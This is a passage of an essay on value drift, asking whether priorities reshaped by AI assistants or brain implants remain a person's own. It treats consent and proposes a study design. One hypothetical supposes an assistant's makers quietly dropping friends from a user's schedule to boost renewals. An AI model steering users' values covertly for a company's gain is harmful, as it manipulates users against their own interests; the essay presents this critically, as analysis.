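A test strict enough to reject Lena's new priorities may also reject values that nearly everyone regards as a person's own. Parents and teachers praise children for honesty long before the children can assess the reasons for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Information Philosopher, points out that educators, too, design their interactions with people to further their own ends. He asks how anyone can tell good education from dubious propaganda and bad brainwashing.

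Love is an even harder case. Frankfurt argues that it need not rest on reasons. Parents usually find their children valuable because they love them, rather than the other way around. A woman who swore that a baby would never come before her career may find, within a week of the birth, that she cares far more about the baby, partly because of hormones, and can't imagine wanting it otherwise. Such a change is faster than Lena's, owes less to argument and is at least as self-ratifying. A man who converts after a vision may also have no reasons that his earlier self would have accepted.

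Mele's idea of bypassing helps with education. A small child has little capacity to assess her own values, so early teaching bypasses little, and good teaching builds the capacity she will later need to question what she learned. For love and conversion, it helps to use a test that rejects only values with a bad history, without requiring every value to have a good one. Nobody engineered the new mother's love, so such a test need not reject it. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) considers a similar choice for theories of when people are responsible for what they do.

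It still has to specify what makes a history bad. A promising sign is that the influence depends on concealment. Being deliberate isn't enough to make influence bad, since good teachers influence their pupils on purpose. But a teacher can tell her pupils that she is trying to make them honest without harming the lesson. Suppose the makers of Lena's assistant left friends out of her morning list because users with empty evenings renew their subscriptions. If they told her, she would probably add Ruth to the list herself.

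This sign would miss a default that nobody had thought about. Such a default is closer to the ordinary luck that shapes everyone's values, such as which colleague sits at the next desk. But it can push a million users in the same direction, and its makers could correct it once they noticed.

The earlier self may also have been worse. Scrooge before the ghosts is a poor judge of Scrooge after them. Most of the patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed felt more themselves with stimulation, so their state before treatment isn't automatically the standard for judging the change. One of them, Adrian, said that his illness had already made him a different person, because for some 45 years he had arranged his habits and even the company he kept around it. If Lena had kept her Thursdays only because she was afraid to refuse anyone, the assistant might have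 freed her by accident. Whether a value is someone's own is a separate question from whether it is a good one to have.

### Harm and lost autonomy

Some writers, such as Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer, would drop the question of identity. They think doctors can judge the effects of deep brain stimulation by asking whether it benefits patients, harms them or reduces their autonomy. Pugh finds the idea of a true self more useful than they do, because patients' views of who they are affect how they experience a change. But he also thinks these changes matter morally largely because they affect well-being and autonomy. The hypersexual patient was worse off because he kept doing things he disapproved of, and we can see this without deciding whether he had become someone else.

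The same questions are a sensible place to start with Lena. She may be sleeping badly, have nobody to call when she is ill, or be unable to take an evening off even when she wants to. Any of these would be a reason to help her, whether or not her new values are her own.

The question of ownership still matters, because autonomy partly depends on it. Pugh argues that a patient with an unwanted urge can still decide whether the treatment is worth it, while a change in his values may alter the basis for that decision. Well-being depends on ownership too. Seeing friends only six times a year is a serious loss for someone who longs for company, but may be no loss for someone who prefers to work. If Lena is healthy, could stop using the assistant tomorrow and is simply glad, it is hard to say whether she has been harmed without deciding how much weight to give what she wanted a year ago.

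## Can a person consent in advance to a change in their own values?

A person can agree in advance to the risk of a change in her values, and sometimes to the change itself if she already knows what it is like. But her agreement does not oblige her later self to approve of the change. As long as she is still competent to decide, the law generally follows her latest wish, even if the change produced that wish.

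### The patient who chose while the current was off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received deep brain stimulation, it was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he could no longer leave his bed. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) adds that the gap between too little current and too much had narrowed as his disease progressed. Eventually, no setting kept his mood and judgement normal while also letting him leave his bed.

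The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but no stimulation, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and was legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward, as he had wished.

The patient had the better claim to decide while unstimulated, because he could then understand and weigh the options, but he would have to live with the decision while manic. This is less troubling than it sounds because he had already lived in both states, so he knew more about what he was choosing than most people who sign a consent form. His doctors could also turn the current down later and ask him again.

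The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient may have felt more authentic with the stimulation on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation rather than anything the patient said. He may simply have dreaded spending the rest of his life in bed. The published summary of the case doesn't show whether his values changed, since mania can lead someone into debt without changing what they care about.

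It is harder to decide which preferences should have authority when a patient is competent in both states. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical woman with a stimulator for Parkinson's disease who develops bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and wants surgeons to try to remove the cancer.

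Meier and D'Sa list five ways to proceed when a patient chooses different treatments in two different states. Doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, her latest choice or her earliest one. They could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could adjust the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one of the five, because they think that would require taking a position on what a self is.

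Showing her the recorded reasons first seems best, since that might settle the disagreement without overruling her as she is with the device on or with it off. If it doesn't, nobody can ask her again in a neutral state, because the device is always either on or off.

### The Russian who tried to bind himself

A person who expects his values to change might try to stop his later self from reversing a decision. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of the man asking her as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks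 her to revoke the document.

Someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. Parfit recognises exceptions when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to withhold. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who no longer exists to release her. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe this, because he holds that the psychological connections that matter between earlier and later selves can weaken over a lifetime.

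Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man had no right to give away that self's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's change of ideals counts as a death, she is his widow. Beck adds that the husband still has many of the young man's memories and traits, so he should keep some of the young man's power to release her.

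Beck's objection about the inheritance implies that consenting in advance to a change in values doesn't bind a person later, whether or not she remains the same self. Lena, the translator whose assistant led her to care more about output and less about her friends, signed up in January. If she is still the same self in December, she can change her mind, and if she is a different self, January's Lena had no authority to commit her.

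A person's earlier wishes may still count for something after their values change. People often feel bound by promises they made to someone who has since died, and Ruth, the friend Lena used to see on Thursdays, could feel a similar loyalty to Lena as she was last January.

### Choosing what one can't yet imagine

L. A. Paul doubts that the earlier self can choose in the usual way. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019), she calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn no other way and changes what she cares about at a basic level. Her imaginary example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but the bite may have given them the desires that make them love it. Her real-life examples include having a first child, emigrating and joining the military.

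People usually make big decisions by imagining and comparing how each option would feel. Paul argues that this method fails for a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent. Someone without children can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and she would judge it afterwards by preferences she doesn't yet have.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that people often know enough from similar experiences to estimate how desirable a new one would be. A woman who helped to bring up her baby brother has some idea of what having her own child would involve. This reply is convincing for many choices, including some medical ones, but a consent form that gives the risk of mania as a percentage can't convey what it is like to be manic and see nothing wrong.

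### Giving each self a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make choices that might change one's values. He spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his own. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), he treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group and should use a weighted average of its members' values.

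*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) explains whose values should carry weight in a decision when a person's values change over time. Future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The article allows the present self to give its own values somewhat more weight, but does not fix the exact weights.

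Suppose Lena knows in January exactly how a year with the assistant would change her, and that her present and future selves each score a year with it and a year without it out of 10.

- Lena five years ago, who gave up a well-paid job to stay with a friend, would give the year without the assistant 9 and the year with it 2.
- Lena in January gives them 8 and 4.
- Lena in December would give whichever year she had lived through a high score. Without the assistant her values would not have changed, and she would give that year 8. With it, her new values would lead her to give that year 10.

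| Weight of past, January and December selves | Year without the assistant | Year with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0%, 20%, 80% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 8.2 | 7.2 |

If Lena gives her past self no weight, she should use the assistant only if her December self gets more than two-thirds of the total weight. Giving her past self some weight raises that threshold.

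The example assumes that a 10 from Lena in December means as much as a 10 from Lena in January, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter of his book to whether such comparisons are possible. A more serious problem is that the assistant itself produced the 10. If a product made its users ecstatic about whatever it had done to them, choosing it would come out best under almost any weighting that gave their future selves a substantial share.

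Pettigrew recognizes a related problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Paul and Cass Sunstein have argued, a person's later approval is a poor test of a nudge that has changed her values. Pettigrew uses his weighted approach to look for a better test. Including the earlier selves helps because, in the example, the December self's enthusiasm then settles the matter only if that self has most of the weight.

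In practice, Lena could not have known how the year would change her. Suppose that in both January and December she would give a 9 to a year in which the assistant handled her deadlines and did not change her values. If her January and December scores count equally, the year in which her values change scores 7 and the year without the assistant scores 8. She should then sign up if the chance of that change is below 50%. It could therefore be reasonable for her to accept the assistant even though she would have refused the change in her values if it had been offered separately. Signing up would show at most that she had accepted a risk, and only if she knew about it.

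### Agreeing to give a device back

Zhao and Lin examine the decision to remove an implant at the end of a trial. Participants often agree to the removal before the trial starts, but by the end a participant may depend on the device and experience it as part of how she acts. Zhao and Lin therefore separate the question of whether her consent was valid when she signed from the question of whether it still justifies removing the device. They think people often confuse the two.

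They think the answer to the first question can be yes and the answer to the second no, under three conditions. She must have agreed to the removal without being able to know what living with the device would be like. Living with it must then have changed her preferences, values or identity in ways that matter morally. And enforcing the agreement must harm her in a way she could not have fully appreciated when she signed.

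One proposal is dynamic consent, in which researchers running a device trial ask the user for consent again at set points. They would first ask when she can control the device reliably. They would ask again when she reports that it has significantly affected her daily life or sense of self, when the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep the device or have it removed. In ordinary care, someone would ask at regular intervals, such as once a year.

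An ethics committee would also keep reviewing participants after implantation. It would check their mental state, how much they depended on the device, any worries about removal, and whether anyone could maintain the device if they kept it. Zhao and Lin estimate this would add three or four reviews over several years.

Their third reform would let a participant leave a study and stop providing data without losing her implant. If the device had become part of how she acts, she would keep it by default unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors could not manage. They point out that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface. They think this may encourage removal if there is no matching arrangement for people who want to keep one.

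Separating the two decisions would have given Patient R, who lost her seizure-warning implant against her wishes, a stronger say. It would not have provided engineers to maintain the implant after its maker ran out of money. Zhao and Lin's procedure requires someone to check whether continued support is realistic, but a committee can't supply that support if nobody will pay for it.

One objection is that serious illness and childbirth also transform people, yet nobody concludes that every earlier agreement needs renewal. Zhao and Lin accept that transformation alone is not enough to require renewed consent, but answer that a long-term implant may combine a direct connection to the brain, lasting dependence, a sense that the device is part of oneself, and the risk that removing it would take away part of the user's ability to act.

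This answer explains why removal can be so harmful, but it makes implants sound more unusual than they are. A surrogate mother faces much the same problem if she has agreed to hand over the baby and finds after the birth that she can't bear to. In both cases, a person promised to give something up before she could know what it would mean to her. Most parents never make such a promise, which is a simpler reason why parenthood seldom raises the problem.

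Zhao and Lin's default also suits some devices better than others. It seems right for an implant that only reads signals to move a robotic hand. But a stimulator can alter mood, and a patient whose stimulator had made him mildly manic might feel that it was part of him and be distressed at the thought of losing it. Zhao and Lin would count both feelings as signs that he should perhaps keep it. They would also assess whether he was competent to decide, but he might pass even if the stimulation had caused his attachment to the device.

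### Consent without an operation

Zhao and Lin note that non-invasive devices may not raise the same problem. But an AI assistant can still meet the first two of their conditions, because a new user can't know what long use will be like and her values may change in the meantime.

Consent is harder to arrange for an assistant than for an implant, because it is hard to say when people should give it. A patient signs before an operation, after someone explains the risks. Lena also signed up on a particular day, but she was only agreeing to get help with deadlines. Many people start by asking for recipes and months later ask the same assistant whether to leave their husbands.

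The product also changes after the user consents. A surgeon would have to ask a patient before replacing an electrode with a newer version, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the user may notice only that it has become more talkative. Her original consent didn't cover the new model's behavior, because that model didn't exist yet.

*Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences arise gradually over long periods. This describes Lena's case better than the vampire's bite does. She never faced a choice between two lives, so she had no chance to apply Paul's or Pettigrew's advice.

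A better system would ask for consent when the user's reliance on the assistant changes. It could ask when she first lets the assistant remember earlier conversations, when she hands it a new kind of decision, such as planning her week, and when the assistant gets a major update. It could also ask when it measures signs of value drift. But informed consent normally includes some idea of how large the risk is, and nobody can yet estimate that for value drift.

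### When the earlier and later selves disagree

Suppose that in January Lena wants to keep her Thursday evenings free, but in December she wants to use them for work. She could have prepared for this change in three ways.

If Lena gives her AI assistant a binding instruction in January to keep her Thursdays free and refuse any later request to fill them, that instruction overrides what she wants in December. In practice, she can cancel her subscription and use a different assistant. Zhao and Lin note that medicine doesn't generally treat advance directives as binding on a competent patient who has changed her mind. They also cite Hurst and Bobier, who argue against using Ulysses contracts in brain-computer interface research. In such a contract, a person asks others to ignore her later objections, as Ulysses asked his crew to when they tied him to the mast.

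Binding instructions make the most sense when the later self can't judge. If the Dutch patient had demanded to leave the ward while manic, his earlier choice would have been a good reason to keep him there, at least until his doctors could turn down the current and ask him again. For a clear-headed person whose values have changed, such an instruction also blocks improvement. Before the ghosts came, Scrooge could have used one to stop himself from later giving his money away. A milder version would make Lena wait two weeks before the assistant dropped her Thursdays. This would stop her from giving them up in one bad week, but it would have little effect on a preference that had been growing since spring.

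If consent must be renewed at set intervals, Lena's view in December overrides the one she held when she first agreed. The assistant asks whether she is still happy with how it plans her week, and she says yes, but her answer proves little if the change itself led her to approve of it.

Renewing consent works better early on. In February, Lena would still have objected to how her priorities were changing. Monthly renewal might have caught the change, but it could also have missed it, because each month would differ only slightly from the last. In December, she should therefore compare her priorities with those she had in January, not November. Meier and D'Sa's idea of recording a patient's reasons would help. If Lena had written down in January why Thursdays mattered to her, she could reread her reasons before deciding whether to renew, without being bound by them.

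When a trusted person is involved, the result depends on that person's powers. The Russian's wife has a veto, so the young man gets his way as long as she keeps her promise. A weaker arrangement gives the trusted person only the right to warn of a change. *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation* (Hurley, 2024) proposes an exercise in which a patient and a caregiver each describe the patient's personality and identity before surgery. If the caregiver later notices a change, the patient can use these descriptions to make a more informed decision about her care.

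Lena could do the same with Ruth. If Ruth raised the alarm in June, neither the earlier nor the later Lena would automatically win. Lena would have to listen to Ruth, who remembered January, look at what they had both written, and then decide. Because Ruth has her own stake in those evenings, she should be able to raise the alarm but have no veto. Lena might also choose a second person who has less to lose.

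An alarm is useful only if the trusted person sees enough of the user to notice a change. By December Ruth seldom sees Lena, who may no longer want her in the role. As a competent adult, Lena must be free to dismiss Ruth, but in January they could agree that she would do it in person, over dinner on a Thursday.

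## How can value drift in augmented people be measured?

Researchers could measure value drift by recording what people care about before they start using an AI system, and then checking whether their values change differently from those of similar people who don't use it. Nobody has done this over months of use. The tools exist, but they all measure things other than values as well, and most don't show whether a person accepts the change.

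Suppose Lena, the translator who came to care more about output and less about her friends, rated the importance of friendship 5 out of 6 in January and 4 in December. She may really care less. She may also have understood the question differently the second time, or been tired and would have ticked 5 on another day. She is also almost a year older, and Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found that people's values keep changing slowly through adulthood. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz names three possible causes of such change: events that affect a whole society, physical decline with age, and events in a person's own life, such as marriage or retirement. If Lena does care less, she may or may not endorse the change.

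Asking a person who uses an AI assistant the same question twice in the same month would show how much her answers vary from week to week. Comparing her with people who have no assistant would account for the effects of age and of events such as a pandemic. Neither method would show whether she understood the question the same way each time, or whether she approved of any change in her values.

### What the usual instruments miss

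Most research on brain implants has used trait inventories, in which people rate how well general descriptions fit them. Wilt and colleagues note that these don't let patients explain which characteristics matter to them. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, add that some changes that damaged relationships often emerged only in long interviews. An inventory might show that Lena is as sociable and conscientious as ever, but not that she now puts work before Ruth.

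The standard instrument for measuring values is Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It contains 57 short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person described. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* explains that the answers yield scores for 19 values.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used this questionnaire to test whether a conversation with an AI changes people's values. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas, each of which set personal goals against duties to others. After each one, they answered a different third of the questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The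 other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it.

People who chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) further towards personal goals than people who read the text. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The chat also took a few minutes longer than the reading and could raise new considerations, so the back-and-forth itself may not have caused the shift. A shift that fades by the next task is not value drift and probably reflects what was on people's minds, so researchers who want to measure drift should not hand out the questionnaire straight after a conversation.

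The scoring can also mislead. Some people rate everything highly, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their scores to show relative priorities. In Rahman's study, concern for others appeared to fall on the adjusted scores, but its raw ratings had barely changed. People had mainly raised their ratings of values such as personal success. Similarly, if Lena came to care more about work but cared about Ruth as much as before, her adjusted score for friendship would fall. Researchers should report both raw and adjusted scores.

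In the Cleveland Clinic study of deep brain stimulation (DBS), patients chose before surgery which characteristics to track. This makes the ratings more relevant to each patient, but requires her to foresee what she might lose. In January, Lena might have listed her patience, her health and her sense of humour, and nobody would have asked about her friends. Merner and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking how much the patient as a whole had stayed the same since the first symptom of Parkinson's disease. An overall rating may catch an unexpected change, but it doesn't show which value changed.

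Relatives can report changes that the person has missed. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients and their families gave similar personality ratings before surgery, but afterwards families reported more apathy and disinhibition than patients did. The earlier agreement makes it less likely that the families simply rate more harshly.

Other evidence for this pattern is weaker. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) reported in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* that relatives noticed impulsiveness that patients had not. However, only 17 relatives answered both before and after surgery. Their ratings rose significantly on only one of four scales and did not differ significantly from patients' ratings on any scale. Across all the questionnaires, Pham and colleagues made 17 comparisons between scores before and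 after surgery. Three were significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

It is even harder to judge whether patients or their relatives are right without ratings from before surgery. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 DBS patients and their relatives to recall how the patient had changed. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the abstract) thought the patient had become less agreeable. Half the patients had lived with the device for at least four years, so both sides were comparing the present with a distant memory. Relatives also see only behaviour, so Ruth can't tell from a cancelled Thursday whether Lena has stopped caring or has too many deadlines.

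Tests of the sense of agency, such as intentional binding, don't help measure value drift, because a person can feel fully in control while pursuing a value she has just acquired.

### When the question changes its meaning

In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, yet in interviews they said the programme had helped them. Howard's team suspected that participants had learned what dogmatism was and now judged themselves more strictly, a change the team called a response shift.

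Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, say that response shift occurs when a change in scores is not fully explained by a change in what the scores are meant to measure. They discuss three ways it can arise, all from research on quality of life. In recalibration, a person's internal scale moves. For example, someone who rates his back pain as 5 out of 10 may call the same pain a 3 after a kidney stone. In reconceptualisation, the person's understanding of what is being measured changes, as when someone who has been depressed begins to count exhaustion as part of mental health. In reprioritisation, the relative importance of different parts of life changes, as when good relationships come to matter more to someone than physical fitness after a car crash.

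Reprioritisation is a change in values, so a study of value drift should measure it, although researchers who study quality of life may want to remove all three effects from their results. Only recalibration and reconceptualisation are errors here. Lena's rating of friendship would rise through recalibration if she met colleagues who never saw anyone and decided that she was devoted by comparison. It would stay high through reconceptualisation if she began to count a thumbs-up on Ruth's holiday photos as keeping in touch. The effects may be difficult to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies based on interviews and similar methods, found that reprioritisation and reconceptualisation commonly occurred together.

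Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 detected some response shift, though only 16% of the individual effects tested showed one. Recalibration typically moved scores by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations, more than half the size of the shift in Rahman's experiment. However, most of the people in these studies had health problems, and using an assistant may change a person's standards less than a serious illness does.

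One way to detect recalibration is the "then-test". In December, researchers would ask Lena how much friendship had mattered to her in January. If she answered 4 but had answered 5 in January, her scale might have moved, or she might have forgotten how much friendship mattered to her then. Vanier and colleagues note that people often reconstruct the past from their present state and their ideas about how much they have changed. Lena's memory would be especially unreliable if her new values made her old life look foolish.

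Rating short descriptions of imaginary people is safer because it doesn't rely on memory. Lena could rate how much friendship matters to a woman who sees her closest friends every two months. If she gave this woman a 2 in January and a 4 in December, Lena's idea of what counts as caring about friendship would have changed.

It also helps to make people choose between the things they value, so that they can't rate everything highly. In one quality-of-life interview that Sawatzky and colleagues describe, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among those areas. Lena can give work more points only by taking some from another area. Like any relative score, though, a shift in points from friendship to work can't show whether friendship became less important to her or work became more important.

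### How often people change their answers anyway

Researchers could avoid relying on people's descriptions of their own values by giving them the same moral choice several times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with kidney transplants. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they stood to gain, and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder to recognise.

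The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Nobody tried to change their minds, but they still gave a different answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues measured this with response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. If Lena saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times, her response stability would be 0.8. Comparing only two occasions would make answers look even less stable, because someone who departs at random from their usual answer one time in five will answer differently on the two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A single changed choice is therefore very weak evidence that someone's values have changed.

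They also estimated the rule behind each person's choices. For every session, they fitted a statistical model of how much weight the person gave each characteristic. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs and calculated how often the models agreed, with an adjustment for chance:

Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

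If two models agreed on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, model stability would be 0.6. The measure is useful because a person can change her answers on close calls while her priorities stay the same, or repeat her answers to six familiar pairs while her priorities change. Model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, 49 had stable responses but unstable models, and 55 had unstable responses but stable models. These counts don't show how many people are unstable, because a median split labels about half of them unstable whatever their scores. Some of the model instability must also be estimation error. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so the fitted model would vary between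 sessions even for someone who applied one fixed rule a little carelessly.

The reasons for a change are even harder to identify. People in the two groups with stable responses tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become bored. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell these explanations apart. A study of drift should therefore ask people to explain some of their choices each time.

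### How large a change has to be

For questionnaire scores, psychologists use the reliable change index, which *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* sets out. It divides a person's change by the standard error of the difference, the typical size of a change that measurement error would produce alone. This depends on test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions:

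Standard error of the difference = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The formula can be used to check the Cleveland Clinic study, which counted a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation. Merner and colleagues report a test-retest reliability of 0.828, so one standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 0.172), or about 1.7 standard errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, noise alone would move about 4.4% of ratings at least that far in each direction. Of the patients' 147 ratings, 6 or 7 would appear to fall and as many would appear to rise. The study recorded 5 falls and 38 rises.

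Merner and colleagues did not make this rough estimate, and it probably understates the noise. The reliability of 0.828 applies to the average of a patient's three ratings, and a single rating is usually less reliable. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.65, noise would produce about 17 falls and 17 rises. The estimate also assumes that the standard deviation is that of the ratings, not of the changes, and ignores that each patient supplied three ratings.

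On either assumption, noise could account for all five falls. One of them may still be a real loss, but the count doesn't show that. There are too many rises for noise to explain, so something probably improved.

A second rating before surgery, a few weeks after the first, would have helped guard against regression to the mean. Without it, someone who happened to rate her patience too highly on the first day would seem to have become less patient at every later rating.

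*Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites average test-retest reliabilities of about 0.65 for Schwartz's questionnaires. At that level, a person's score has to change by about 1.6 standard deviations to count as a reliable change on the usual 5% test. A study could therefore detect a modest average change in a large group without being able to identify anyone who had changed. The threshold may be too strict for the values people care about most, because *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that these are much more stable than the rest. If friendship had been someone's highest value for years, a fall in its score would be stronger evidence of real change than the same fall in a value they had never thought much about.

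### A study that could work

A feasible study would recruit people who want an AI assistant to help plan their weeks but don't have one yet. They would first complete the questionnaires twice. They would also divide 100 points among the values they chose, rate a few imaginary people, and make some repeated choices, giving brief reasons for them. Teng and colleagues also recorded how long and how often participants had used AI, why they used it, and how dependent on it they felt. A longer study should do the same, because this experience might affect how much people change.

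Each participant would then write down which changes she would accept. She should do this before she knows which group she is in. Lena might write that she would be happy to become more ambitious, but not if it made her care less about her friends.

A computer would randomly assign half the participants to start using the assistant at once and half to wait six months. The waiting group makes it possible to calculate drift:

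Drift = (users' later score − users' first score) − (controls' later score − controls' first score)

Suppose the average importance of friendship fell from 5.0 to 4.6 among users and from 4.9 to 4.8 among controls. The drift would be the users' change minus the controls' change, or −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. Rahman and colleagues used the same calculation because their control group also changed. For an individual, researchers can subtract the control group's average change before calculating the reliable change index, much as *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* did to allow for improvement from practice at a test.

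The calculation removes the average effects of age, public events and repeated testing, because both groups experience them. It does not remove a response shift that the assistant causes, so the study also needs the imaginary people. Averages can also hide drift in opposite directions, so researchers should check whether individual changes vary more among users than among controls.

Two people who know the participant would rate her at the start and end of the study. They should rate what they have seen, such as whether she calls when someone is ill, and say how often they have met her. They will probably know whether she has the assistant, which may influence their ratings. People who don't know which group she is in could rate her written reasons for her choices instead.

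After six months, half the users would spend four weeks without the assistant while the others kept it, and then they would swap. A computer would again decide who went first. If friendship became more important to users again while they were without the assistant, that would be good evidence that continued use had been making it less important. If it didn't, the assistant might still have caused the change, since a habit that took months to form may last longer than four weeks.

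This design is harder to apply to implants. Pham and colleagues note that patients suitable for a control group would also be candidates for surgery, so making them wait raises an ethical problem. Researchers also can't expect Parkinson's patients to go a month without stimulation if that leaves them unable to move. Shorter periods without it might be possible, but they would reveal only effects that fade quickly.

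### Asking people whether they approve

After measuring Lena's values, the researchers would show her what had changed and ask whether she accepts the new priority and whether she accepts how she came to have it. They should ask these questions last, because someone who has just learned that her score for friendship fell may adjust her next answers to compensate.

The researchers would ask her both questions while she was using the assistant and again at the end of her four weeks without it. Objections both times would be the clearest evidence of drift she did not endorse. If she approved with the assistant but objected without it, her approval might depend on continued use, and the researchers should not simply count it as endorsement. Approval both times would be more reassuring, particularly if she had said in January that she would accept such a change. Even then, a change that made her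 approve of it could survive a month's break.

Her statement from January is useful because the assistant had no part in it, but it shouldn't be treated as decisive. The study should separately report how much drift occurred, how much of it people had ruled out in advance, and how much they objected to afterwards, because a single combined score would hide the cases where the earlier and later answers disagree.

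A questionnaire about how fully people have made their values their own could supplement these questions. The Values Internalization Scale is one candidate, but its scores five weeks apart correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, so it would not reliably detect small changes in an individual.

### Sample size, drop-out and privacy

With a reliability of 0.65, a study with about 275 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 0.2 standard deviations. For a drift of 0.4, about 70 in each group would be enough. The correlation between scores six months apart may well be lower than 0.65, in which case both groups would need to be larger. Testing all 19 values would also require larger groups, because researchers would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. They could instead choose two or three values in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

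A six-month study would have to enrol many more people than it needs at the end. Keswani's study lasted no more than two weeks, but of the 1,410 people who began, 404 provided at least three valid sessions and only 132 completed all five. If a six-month study also kept 29%, the share who provided at least three valid sessions, it would need about 1,900 people to end up with 550. Better pay and fewer sessions would probably keep more of them.

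Drop-out can also bias the result. Participants who have come to rely heavily on the assistant may refuse to give it up for a month, and those who dislike its effect on them may leave after a week. The remaining participants would then show less drift than the full starting group. Researchers should keep everyone in their randomly assigned groups when comparing results, and ask participants at the start for permission to contact their relatives if they stop answering.

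Even a study of this size could miss a serious unwanted change that affected one user in 90.

The data would be unusually sensitive. A list of what someone cares about, with a record of which suggestions changed it, would help anyone who wanted to persuade her. Lena's conversations would also contain details about Ruth, who never agreed to take part. The company that makes the assistant should not receive individual value scores. Software on Lena's computer could count how often the assistant mentioned work and friends, and researchers could collect only the totals.

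Measuring people's values may change them. Rahman and colleagues note that asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, and that repeating the questionnaire may have made their participants think about values more than usual. Developers can restart an AI model before asking it the same question again, but Lena will remember January's questionnaire. Because she wrote that she didn't want to lose touch with her friends, she may call Ruth more often. The study would then find less drift than occurs among ordinary users. Comparing users with controls may not correct this, because writing the statement might reduce drift only in people whose values would otherwise have drifted.

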